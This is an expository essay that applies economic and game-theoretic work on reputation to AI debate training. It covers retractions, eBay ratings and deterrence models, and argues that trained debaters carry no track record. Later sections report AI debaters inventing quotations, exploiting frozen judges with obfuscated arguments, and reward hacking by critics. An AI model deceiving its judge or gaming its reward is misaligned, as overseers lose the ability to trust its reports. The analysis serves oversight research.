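Authors who stayed in science after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators than similar authors without one, and gained more new ones, although the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, also found that stigma rarely affected collaboration, perhaps because colleagues often know the scientist personally and have better evidence than a retraction notice. The authors who stayed may also be the ones their colleagues had already forgiven.

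Not every study finds a loss of citations. In *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, Maimone, Appel and colleagues (2025) found no significant fall in citations in the three years after 15 scholars were publicly accused of scientific misconduct. Their estimate was negative, however, and the sample was so small that they could easily have missed a loss as large as those reported in other studies. The accused scholars did publish far fewer papers. Another 15 scholars, accused of sexual misconduct, lost significantly more citations than their controls, though the accusations had no bearing on whether their results were true. Yet when Maimone and colleagues surveyed 240 academics, they said they would be more likely to cite scholars accused of sexual misconduct than those accused of scientific misconduct. Citations therefore reflect disapproval as well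 as doubts about accuracy, and scientists may not know how much each affects whom they cite.

### Sellers on eBay

A buyer on eBay pays a stranger for goods, and the seller's description is a claim the buyer can't check until the parcel arrives. In the early 2000s, the buyer could then rate the seller +1, 0 or −1. eBay subtracted the number of people who had left negative ratings from the number who had left positive ones, and showed the result next to everything the seller listed.

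Comparing the prices of sellers with good and bad ratings can mislead, because a seller with good ratings may also take better photographs or stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with an experiment. An established dealer in vintage postcards prepared matched pairs of lots. He offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual identity and the other under one of several new identities he also ran. Buyers would pay more to the established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price, or about $1.20 on a $15 item. An established seller who registers again under a new name gives up roughly this advantage.

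This is the value of having a good record instead of none. To test the effect of a bad entry, Resnick and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings. It made no difference to what buyers would pay. This was surprising because sellers received negative ratings only about 1% of the time, and a rare event should be informative. Buyers may have trusted the new sellers too little for a bad rating to matter, or they may not have looked beyond the total score. One earlier observational study found that a third negative rating cut the price of collectible coins by 11%, but others found no effect.

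Established sellers seem to suffer more from a negative rating. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tracked sellers over time and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% when a seller received a first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. The study was observational, so the rating may not have caused the whole fall. A seller who has started to neglect the business might receive a bad rating and lose sales for the same reason. But the pattern is consistent with the first negative rating changing buyers' minds about a seller they had trusted, and later ones mostly confirming what buyers already think.

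### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

A bad record also makes people slow to accept a true claim. In 1984 Louis de Branges, a mathematician at Purdue University, announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which had been open since 1916. The conjecture concerns functions of the form

*f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …*

that never take the same value at two different points of the disc |z| < 1. It states that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Mathematicians had proved this for only the first few coefficients.

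Many mathematicians doubted de Branges's new proof because he had announced false results before, including a proof in 1964 of another famous conjecture, on invariant subspaces. The new proof was part of a book-length manuscript that would take a long time to check. Suppose that one in twenty such manuscripts from authors with similar records turns out to be right, and that each takes three months to check. A mathematician who checked them all would spend five years for each correct proof. Each reader can reasonably decline to check them, but if every reader declines, nobody finds the correct one.

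Specialists at the Steklov Institute in Leningrad gave de Branges a hearing, worked through the argument with him over several months and confirmed it. The proof also depended on an inequality that others could accept with little trust in him. Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, tested it by computer, and Richard Askey recognised that it followed from a theorem he and George Gasper had already published. The version de Branges published in 1985 was only 16 pages long.

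Discounting therefore caused a delay of some months, which might have been much longer if nobody had been willing to read the proof. The doubters may still have been right about the odds. De Branges later announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but other mathematicians have not accepted that proof.

### What these records depend on

These records work only if someone eventually establishes that a claim was false. McElroy could compare what the government had told two courts, and a buyer can check the goods when the parcel arrives. In science, an error or fraud may never come to light. Azoulay and colleagues point out that their figures cover only scientists who were caught, and that undetected fraud probably brings its authors prestige, funding and better trainees. The flaw in an obfuscated argument may also never be found, but the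 argument can still count against its author if someone later shows by other means that the conclusion was false.

The people who will hear the arguer next also have to learn about the error. In Memon and colleagues' data, 75.4% of retracted papers received no online attention in the six months before and after the retraction. The more attention a retraction received, the wider the gap between the share of its authors who left publishing and the share of similar authors who did. The way a record is displayed can also matter. According to Resnick and colleagues, an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's research found that a seller's percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying that percentage in 2003. Buyers could already look up the underlying ratings before then.

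Finally, reputation works as a check only if the arguer will need people's trust again. The Justice Department is in court every day, and a police officer may testify many times in a career. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving the site than they did on average. Bad ratings may have driven them out, or sellers who had already decided to leave may have stopped taking care. An ordinary witness may testify only once and has little reputation with future juries to protect, so courts rely more on cross-examination and the threat of prison for perjury.

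## Why the prospect of losing trust deters lying

An arguer who will need people's trust again may avoid making a false claim because, if caught, it would lose future trust or reward. Game theorists have worked out when this deterrent is enough to keep someone honest, and when it fails or makes honest people less candid.

### When a single lie pays

Suppose an adviser earns v in each period that people trust her, and nothing once they stop. A lie would bring her an extra g immediately, but there is a probability q that someone will expose it d periods from now, which would end her income for good.

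She values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.95 could mean that she is impatient. It could also mean that she has a 5% chance each period of leaving the business, so that she can expect to last about 20 periods. Her income from period d onwards is worth

*v·δ^d + v·δ^(d+1) + v·δ^(d+2) + … = v·δ^d / (1 − δ)*

She would lose this with probability q, so the lie doesn't pay if

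*g ≤ q · δ^d · v / (1 − δ)*

If v is 1, the right-hand side gives the largest gain she would forgo, measured in periods of honest income:

| Discount factor δ | Chance of exposure q | Delay d | Largest gain she would forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 | about 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 10 | about 0.12 |
| 0 | any | 1 or more | 0 |

The prospect of exposure still deters most lies if critics are slow to find the flaw in an argument but have an even chance of finding it eventually. Delaying exposure from one period to ten weakens the deterrent by only about a third. If critics will probably never find the flaw, almost no deterrent remains. With a 1% chance of exposure after ten periods, the adviser would lie for an eighth of a period's income. To deter a lie worth one full period's income, δ would have to be about 0.991, which means she expects to stay in business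 for about 110 periods. If one step in a 1,024-step argument is bad, twenty random checks in the next period would deter only lies that gain her less than 0.37 of a period's income.

When δ is zero, the adviser doesn't care about anything that happens later, so even certain exposure does not deter lying. The same is true of a debater whose reward depends only on the present verdict.

However, q is the chance that someone shows, by any means, that the conclusion is false, which can be much higher than the chance that someone finds the bad step in the argument. Obfuscated arguments are therefore most tempting when the conclusion is also hard to check.

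The chance of exposure can also depend on whether anyone follows the advice. Camara and Dupuis give the example of Sarah, who advises Jamal not to invest in Rajeev's start-up. If the start-up never gets funding, Jamal will never learn whether it would have made money. A false warning can therefore be safer for an adviser than a false reassurance, because people who heed the warning prevent the outcome that would have exposed it.

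The condition applies to an adviser with no other lies to hide. If she tells two lies at once, each with an independent 50% chance of exposure in the next period, the second raises her total chance of exposure only from 50% to 75%. She would therefore forgo a gain of at most 4.75 to avoid the second lie, half the figure for the first. The condition also includes only the income she would lose if exposed, which is less if she can start again under a new name.

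### Why listeners would punish a lie

The adviser's calculation assumes that people will stop trusting her after a lie. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses a simple game to examine when they would. A firm chooses high or low effort while a customer, who can't yet see the effort, chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's:

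| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gains 1 by making less effort, so if the firm and the customer play only once, the firm makes low effort. The customer expects this and buys the cheap product, and each gets 1. Both would have done better with high effort and the expensive product.

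Now suppose that the firm faces a new customer in every period, with no known end, and that each customer can see what the firm did before. Customers could buy the expensive product as long as the firm has always made high effort, and switch permanently to the cheap one once it hasn't. By making low effort, the firm then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later period. In the condition above, g, v, q and d all equal 1, so the firm stays honest if 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

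But customers might also expect low effort whatever the firm has done. They would then always buy the cheap product, and the firm would have no reason to put in high effort. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Mailath notes that when δ is at least 1/2, the firm's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. Patience therefore makes deterrence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

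### Uncertainty about who is arguing

The problem is worse when everyone knows in advance when the end will come. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, a store has branches in many towns and faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. If a competitor enters, the store can either start a price war that hurts them both or give way. In the last town, the store has no later competitor to deter, so it gives way. The competitor in the second-to-last town can foresee this and knows that a price war there would deter nobody, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. A reputation for honesty would unravel in the same way if everyone knew which of an adviser's reports would be the last.

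Most people would expect the store to fight early on, and competitors to take notice. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain this by supposing that competitors see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than give way. A weak store that gives way even once reveals that it is weak, so it has a reason to fight as a strong one would.

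Suppose there are 100 towns and the competitors think at first that the store has a 10% chance of being strong. A competitor gains 1/2 if the store gives way and loses 1/2 if it fights. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 97 competitors stay out, because even a weak store would probably fight them. The 98th enters, and a weak store fights with probability 1/3. If the store does fight, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is strong to

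*0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25*

and the next competitor may stay out. In the last town a weak store always gives way. With 1,000 towns, the first 997 competitors would stay out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation and Reputation*, developed the same idea in the same issue of the journal, in response to the view that price wars cost the aggressor too much to be rational.

If an adviser who never lies takes the place of the strong store in this story, an ordinary adviser has a reason to tell the truth for most of a long career, so that clients will think she is the honest kind. She becomes more likely to lie as her career nears its end, much as eBay sellers received more bad ratings shortly before they left the site.

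### Building trust in order to spend it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy. The listener can judge the speaker's reliability only from past conduct, so an enemy can gain by giving accurate and valuable information for a while and later telling a lie that exploits the resulting trust.

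The deterrence condition suggests that an enemy will lie when the gain outweighs the value of keeping a listener's trust. Suppose she would forgo any gain up to 9.5 to keep that trust. On most questions, a lie would gain her between 1 and 9, so she answers truthfully. When a lie would gain her 10, she tells it. A listener who checked her record beforehand would find no false claims in it.

That record also wouldn't help the listener tell whether she is a friend or an enemy. If both answer small questions truthfully, twenty true answers are equally likely from either, so a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that she was a friend should still think so. A listener who instead treated the twenty answers as a fair sample, and used the earlier formula for the two engineers, would put the chance that her next answer is true at 21/22, or about 95%.

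The listener still benefits from the true answers, which an enemy with no reputation to build might not have given. Whether that benefit makes up for the final lie depends on how much more is at stake in the question the enemy lies about. Sobel uses the same reasoning to explain why people enter long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

Someone who builds trust in order to betray it may be able to do so repeatedly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers can see only a limited number of past periods. Once the last betrayal is out of view, the seller always exploits the customers again. Their trust then recovers gradually until the record looks clean, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

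### How much a patient arguer can secure

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. They compare a long-lived player's payoff with its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would earn if it could publicly commit to the course of action that suits it best. Mailath's firm would commit to high effort and earn 2. If the audience sees even a small chance that the player is a type that always follows that course of action, then the player's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1.

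In symbols, let μ₀ be the probability that the audience initially gives to the committed type, S the Stackelberg payoff and m the lowest payoff possible in any period. Let r be a probability such that the audience responds as the player wishes whenever it thinks the committed action more than r likely. Then

*average payoff ≥ δ^K · S + (1 − δ^K) · m, where K = log μ₀ / log r, rounded down*

The average here gives later periods less weight, in line with δ. Wolitzky's proof supposes that the firm always chooses high effort. Each time customers see high effort after thinking it at most r likely, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability they give the committed type by at least 1/r. That probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most K times. In every other period, customers buy the expensive product. The firm could secure the resulting average payoff by always choosing high effort, so no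 equilibrium can give it less.

In Mailath's game, customers prefer the expensive product if they think high effort is more than 50% likely, so r is 1/2 and each surprise at least doubles the probability of the committed type. Starting from 1%, six doublings give 64%, and a seventh would exceed 100%. The firm therefore has at most six bad periods, in which it earns 0. Its average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.47 if δ is 0.95 and 1.88 if δ is 0.99. If customers had no doubt about the firm's type, its average payoff could have been only 1.

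The bound can also be too low to be useful. If customers see only a one-in-a-million chance that the firm is the committed type, there may be 19 bad periods. With δ at 0.95, the bound then falls to about 0.75, less than the 1 that the firm can always get by making low effort. The arguer also has to last long enough to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which a player's actions can lead to its permanent removal, possibly before the audience has learned enough to trust it. For example, an adviser who needs six assignments to win a client's confidence may lose the job after two.

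Levine and Fudenberg also warn that the result must be modified when the two sides don't move simultaneously, because the audience may not be able to distinguish between strategies. For example, a customer who buys nothing never learns how hard the firm would have worked. Likewise, an adviser whom nobody consults can't show that she is honest.

Honesty also differs from high effort in that an honest adviser says different things on different occasions. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, therefore study a patient player who announces an intended action in each period and builds a reputation for honesty rather than for any particular action.

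### Records that travel

In these models, every new customer knows how the firm treated earlier ones. Suppose instead that an adviser has 100 clients who don't talk to each other, and she sees one each period in rotation. If she lies to a client, she risks losing only that client's business, and the client won't return for 100 periods. With δ at 0.95 and an even chance that the client finds out before returning, that risk would deter her only from lies that gain her less than 0.003 periods' income. If all the clients shared what they knew by the next period, the figure would be 9.5, as in the table.

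The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that cooperation can survive in societies whose members keep changing partners, even if people know only how their own partners have treated them. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, and cheating spreads until it reaches the original offender. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain in *Sustaining Cooperation* that such contagion can support cooperation in large groups, where people know little about each other's past behaviour. Small groups that can see what their members do can exclude the offender instead.

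Contagion is a crude punishment, since most of the people it hurts have done nothing wrong. Kandori also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with their conduct. A stranger then needs to know only the label, and can punish the offender without starting a wave of cheating.

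Someone has to keep the labels accurate, and people have to consult them. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how private judges might have done this for merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs. Before a deal, a merchant could pay the judge to say whether the other party had any unpaid judgments. A cheated merchant could complain to the judge, who could award damages but couldn't force anyone to pay. The judge recorded any trader who didn't pay, and later partners could refuse to deal with him. Only merchants who had made the enquiry before a deal could complain afterwards, so every merchant had a reason to pay for it instead of relying on others to punish cheats.

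In this system, two merchants who might never meet again still had reason to treat each other honestly. The deterrence condition still applies, but v now includes everything the trader would earn from people who consult the judge.

### Liars who pass as unlucky

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. Even an honest adviser is then sometimes wrong, so the public can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

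Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts are right 80% of the time. A dishonest adviser has equally good information but reverses it in one forecast in ten, so hers are right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). She is only 1.3 times as likely as the honest adviser to get a forecast wrong. A client who starts out thinking the two kinds of adviser are equally likely would typically need about 280 forecasts to become 95% sure of having the dishonest one. By then she would have lied about 28 times. If the information were always right, her first lie would have exposed her.

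Noise therefore weakens deterrence even when everyone eventually learns which claims were false, because an adviser who makes a false claim loses a little trust instead of all of it. Someone who builds an obfuscated argument can also excuse a false step as a mistake, since an honest author could have made one somewhere in 1,024 steps.

Clients could respond by punishing every error severely, but this would also punish honest advisers. Mailath's firm faces this problem if customers see only whether a meal was good. Suppose high effort produces a good meal 90% of the time and low effort 50% of the time. If customers are sure the firm is ordinary, it can earn at most 1.75 on average, compared with 2 when they can see its effort. It earns less because, to keep it honest, customers must sometimes leave after a bad meal even though the firm made a high effort.

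### Reputations that fade

Reputations can also wear away when the audience sees a player's actions only through noisy signals. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove that such a player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it wouldn't choose if it had no reputation to protect. The proof assumes that any signal can follow any action, and that the audience could identify the player's behaviour from enough observations.

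A single lie does less damage to a better reputation. Suppose that a wrong answer is four times as likely from a liar as from an honest adviser. One wrong answer would lower a client's confidence that an adviser is honest from 50% to 20%, but a client who started at 99.9% would only drop to 99.6%. An adviser whom everyone trusts can therefore lie occasionally and lose almost no trust. If she keeps lying, the wrong answers add up, and her clients eventually learn that she is dishonest.

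This is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's bound, which they later extended to noisy signals, because the bound concerns the player's average payoff as measured at the start, which depends mostly on the early periods. If δ is 0.95, the periods after the first hundred carry only about 0.6% of the total weight. A player can therefore do well on average even if its reputation later collapses. *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2015), calls the bound "asymptotically irrelevant" under imperfect monitoring.

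The collapse is much less certain when clients can observe every lie, because a single lie then reveals that the adviser isn't the committed type, and she can't exploit her reputation gradually. Cripps and his colleagues also suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing the audience's uncertainty. In one model that Wolitzky describes, the player's type has a small chance of changing in each period. Clients can then never become so sure of an adviser that they ignore her mistakes.

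### Honest advisers who shade their advice

Reputation can also give an honest adviser a reason to lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects her of bias towards one decision. To protect her reputation, she avoids recommending that decision, even when she knows it is right.

Suppose that an engineer must report whether a bridge is safe for heavier lorries, and that the town council thinks there is a 50% chance that a haulage firm is paying her. A paid engineer would always call the bridge safe. An honest one would do so only if her tests supported it, which happens half the time. If the council takes reports at face value, a report of "safe" raises the chance that she is in the firm's pay to

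*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3*

while a report of "unsafe" lowers it to zero. An honest engineer who finds that the bridge is safe can protect her name by saying that it isn't. If the bridge later proves safe, that doesn't clear an engineer who said so, because a paid one would have said the same. A mistaken warning would still look honest.

Once the council realises that honest engineers do this, a report of "unsafe" is no longer good evidence about the bridge. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. In the repeated version of his model, she cares about her reputation because it affects whether people will believe her later. A larger v therefore makes liars more careful, but it also gives honest advisers more reason to lie to protect their reputations.

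An adviser who wants to seem competent can also be tempted to hide evidence. Suppose 90% of bridges like this one are safe and an engineer's test gives the right result 70% of the time. If the test indicates that the bridge is unsafe, there is still a 79% chance it is safe. If her reputation depends on how often she is right, she will call it safe, and the council won't hear about a result that raised the estimated risk from 10% to 21%. The problem would be smaller if the council asked for a probability and kept a record of how well calibrated her estimates were.

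The distortion can also go in the opposite direction from the one Morris describes. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, identify circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular side for the sake of their reputation. So a council can't correct for the distortion by assuming that every engineer is too cautious.

In the worst case, concern for reputation destroys the market for advice. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this in 2003 using the example of a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and customers can't tell which. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine, so each replacement makes future customers more suspicious, and after enough replacements they would stop coming. An honest mechanic who is one replacement away from that point will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine.

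But a mechanic who gives every car a tune-up is no use to customers, so they stop coming after one fewer engine replacement. An honest mechanic at that earlier point then has the same reason to avoid replacing engines, and the argument repeats. If the mechanic is patient enough, he loses nearly all his business even though he is honest and customers at first thought he probably was.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two key features of such cases: customers are free to stay away, and anything the expert does that would attract them might also look like a sign of dishonesty. A court that has to hear a witness isn't free to stay away, but both features may be present when a client chooses a consultant. The collapse need not happen if customers think it likely enough that the expert is committed to doing the right repair regardless of the effect on his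 reputation.

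## What a trained debater lacks

Customers can leave a mechanic who replaces too many engines, because they remember what he did and have other garages to choose from. The judge in a standard AI debate remembers nothing about the debaters, so a model's lies in earlier debates don't count against it in the next one.

### What a record needs

A track record can keep an arguer honest only under certain conditions:

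- The record has a bearer that lasts from one claim to the next.
- The judge of a new claim remembers, or can look up, what happened to the old ones.
- The arguer has a stake in later debates.
- The arguer has no cheap way to start afresh.

A police officer on a Giglio list meets all four conditions. The list names the officer, prosecutors consult it, the officer's career depends on testifying again, and the officer can't realistically change identity. Deterrence requires all four. Discounting an arguer's claims doesn't require the arguer to care about the future, because a record still helps predict whether the next claim is true.

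On the internet, people can often escape a bad record by choosing a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that a lot of cooperation can survive this if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players who already have good reputations. A cheat who takes a new name then has to accept that treatment again.

If the adviser lies, she has an even chance of being exposed in the next period. She values each period's income at 0.95 of the one before, so she would forgo any gain from lying of up to 9.5 periods' income. If she could take a new name and win clients' trust immediately, exposure would cost her nothing and she would tell any lie that paid. If she could take a new name but clients paid every newcomer nothing for ten periods, she would forgo gains of up to about 3.8 periods' income. But honest newcomers would also go unpaid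 for those ten periods and lose about 40% of the value of their careers.

Trusting newcomers until they misbehave would be fairer to the honest ones, but it would let cheats regain trust by returning under new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than the one in which newcomers are treated worse until they earn trust. The seminar slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* list charging for identifiers as one remedy. A fee discourages people from changing names, but it may also keep out honest people who can't afford it.

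A debater in training starts every debate with no track record. The judge could treat every debater as an untrusted newcomer and reject whatever it can't check, but it would then also reject honest arguments that are too long to check.

People can also share a record. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Tirole treats a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also consider how the group has behaved. Suppose what they can see of someone's record is twice as likely to come from an honest person as from a dishonest one. If 90% of the group is honest, they should think there is a 95% chance that this person is honest. If only half the group is honest, the same record gives 67%. If the record were 100 times as likely to come from an honest person as from a dishonest one, the figures would be 99.9% and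 99%, and membership would hardly matter.

Tirole shows that new members of a group can suffer for what earlier members did, long after those members have left. He also works out when a group can rebuild its reputation. A new version of an AI model could be in the same position as a new government lawyer if judges held the conduct of earlier versions against it.

### What a debater's record could belong to

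It is less obvious what the bearer would be for an AI debater than for a person. There are at least four candidates:

| Bearer | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A single running copy | One debate | It is gone before anyone checks its claims later |
| A role, such as critic | As long as the rules keep the role | Different weights fill the role as training goes on |
| A checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights | Until developers delete it | Training soon moves on to other weights |
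| A line of checkpoints from one training run | The whole run | Old entries may not describe the current weights |

During a debate, a judge can keep a short record of a single copy of the debater by noting when it contradicts itself. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule makes this easier. But the record can't include anything discovered after the debate, which is when people are most likely to find out that an obfuscated argument's conclusion is false.

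A track record for a role is useful only if the role marks a consistent difference between debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge saw the debaters in random order, so a record for whichever came first would have mixed results from both. "Proposer" and "critic" are better labels because each role has its own task and incentives.

A checkpoint's weights never change, so its past claims should be a good guide to its next ones on similar questions. Researchers in the same study compared checkpoints by having them debate one another and giving them Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. But the ratings were based on wins rather than true claims, and they were meant for the researchers rather than the judge.

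A deployed checkpoint may answer questions for months, long enough to build a real track record. But rewards no longer change its weights, so the prospect of losing trust could deter the model only if it considered that prospect while deciding what to say.

A series of checkpoints from one training run does respond to reward, and later checkpoints inherit a record they did not make, as later members of Tirole's group do. That record can quickly become misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic frequently conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so by the end. A judge who relied on the critic's early record would have taken its later objections far too seriously.

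### Why debate training leaves reputation out

Even with a suitable bearer, the usual way of training debaters gives reputation nothing to do:

1. A debater's reward depends only on the verdict in the current episode.
2. The judge is usually fixed during training and sees only the current transcript.
3. In self-play, both sides have the same weights, so a record of the model as a whole can't favour either side.

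In Google DeepMind's study, the judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. If someone proves a year later that the answer was wrong, neither reward changes.

The study also froze the judge's weights and gave it no earlier debates to read, so it would treat a critic's thousandth invented quotation the same way as the first. A person who had repeatedly caught the same critic inventing quotations would probably start checking them.

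The formula for the two engineers also applies to self-play. Suppose a model whose claims have been right 90% of the time argues both sides of a question. The chance that the first side is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.1, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.9. The odds are therefore even, as they would be if the model had been right 99% or 20% of the time.

### Memory in the weights and in the judge

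One objection is that a debater's weights persist between debates. If it loses because the judge sees through a lie, training makes similar lies less likely in later debates. This is arguably better than a loss of trust, because a debater that stops lying doesn't need years to regain it.

Training changes the debater's policy only in response to the judge's verdict. A client who learns that an adviser lied to her last year can stop trusting the adviser now. But in debate training, a lie the judge missed has already been rewarded, which makes similar lies more likely. The judge would miss the lie almost every time if the argument were deeply obfuscated.

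Even in self-play, separate track records for each role can help a judge choose between the debaters. The same model might give correct answers three-quarters of the time as proposer but raise groundless objections most of the time as critic. A judge who knew both records would have good reason to favour the proposer.

Retraining a judge on past debates can also give it a kind of memory. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a judge made by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated. The judge may in effect have learned how reliable consultants are as a class.

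This sort of memory is about kinds of arguments and roles, so the judge can't use it to find out whether this particular debater has lied before. The memory also depends on the verdicts in the training data. If people accepted obfuscated arguments, the judge would learn to accept them too.

### Human judges who didn't know who was arguing

Human debaters, unlike trained AI debaters, could in principle build reputations, since they come back and human judges remember them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story defended a right and a wrong answer, and revealed short quotations to a judge who couldn't read it. Judges were right in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of consultancies.

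The judges did not see who was arguing. Participants learned one another's identities only after filling in a feedback form about the debate, which asked whether they knew or could guess who else had taken part. Many participants knew each other. Twelve were undergraduates on the same university debating team, and six were members of the research team.

A judge who recognised a debater would have learned little about who was right, because the researchers assigned the sides at random. But knowing that the debater was skilled could still have helped the judge interpret a weak argument from them.

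The debaters did have a stake in later debates. Michael and colleagues ranked them on two leaderboards, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers, and asked them to maximise their average scores. Those scores depended on the probability the judge gave to the debater's answer, so the lasting record again measured persuasion.

Even so, the judges developed a norm against lying. Without being told to punish lies heavily, they usually decided strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious one. The norm sometimes counted against the correct answer. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending that answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. A judge who sees only one debate has little evidence of whether such a slip is typical of the debater.

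Michael and colleagues propose that future AI judges keep receiving human verdicts as debates cover new subjects and debaters improve, so that debaters can't exploit the same weakness indefinitely. These verdicts would give the judge a record of new tactics, but wouldn't by themselves identify who had used them.

### Repeated play without a repeated game

Reputation acts as a check only when a player's choice today changes how others will treat the player tomorrow, and the player takes this into account. Training can look like the repeated games in which reputations form, because it involves thousands of debates, but repetition alone is not enough.

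Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, analyse debate as a game that two learning algorithms play many times. They measure how well a player learns by its regret. In its most common form, this is

*regret = the most it could have earned by always making the same choice − what it earned*

The regret calculation holds the opponent's past moves fixed. If both players keep their regret low, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player could do better on average by committing in advance to a single choice.

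Mailath's firm shows what this leaves out. Suppose the firm exerts high effort for 100 periods and customers buy the expensive product every time. The firm earns 2 per period, or 200 in total. With the same purchases, low effort would have earned 3 per period, or 300 in total. The firm's regret is therefore 100, and an algorithm designed to reduce regret will move towards low effort.

That comparison is wrong if customers remember. Customers who stopped buying the expensive product after seeing low effort would have given the firm 3 in the first period and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 102, so a patient firm would prefer the 200. But the regret formula counts purchases that customers would not have made from a firm with a bad reputation.

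The learning algorithms can reach only the outcome of a single round, in which the firm chooses low effort and customers buy the cheap product. In any pattern that includes some high effort, the firm would gain by committing to low effort. This rules out the patterns that sustain high effort when customers have memories.

The game that Chen and colleagues describe also has no customer. The only players are the two debaters, and the judge's verdict only determines their rewards. Debate training for language models doesn't follow the paper's algorithm exactly, but it leaves out the customer too. A typical update compares several attempts at a question and makes the better-rewarded statements more likely, without accounting for trust the model might lose in later debates. If the judge is frozen, the model has no such trust to lose. Even if researchers retrained the judge every week, an ordinary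 update would not count the effect of today's lie on next week's verdicts.

### Critics that condemned every proposal

Two experiments from 2026 show how critics behave when nothing carries over from one debate to the next. In July, Wells and colleagues reported training debaters on competition mathematics, work that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent. A proposer solved a problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critic, who then had the last word.

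Qwen3-30B-A3B played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B in another. Wells and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer faced no critic, and with training on the known correct answers. They expected consultancy to do worst and training on the correct answers to do best.

With the weak judge, the methods ranked in that order, with both versions of debate between consultancy and training on the answers. Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

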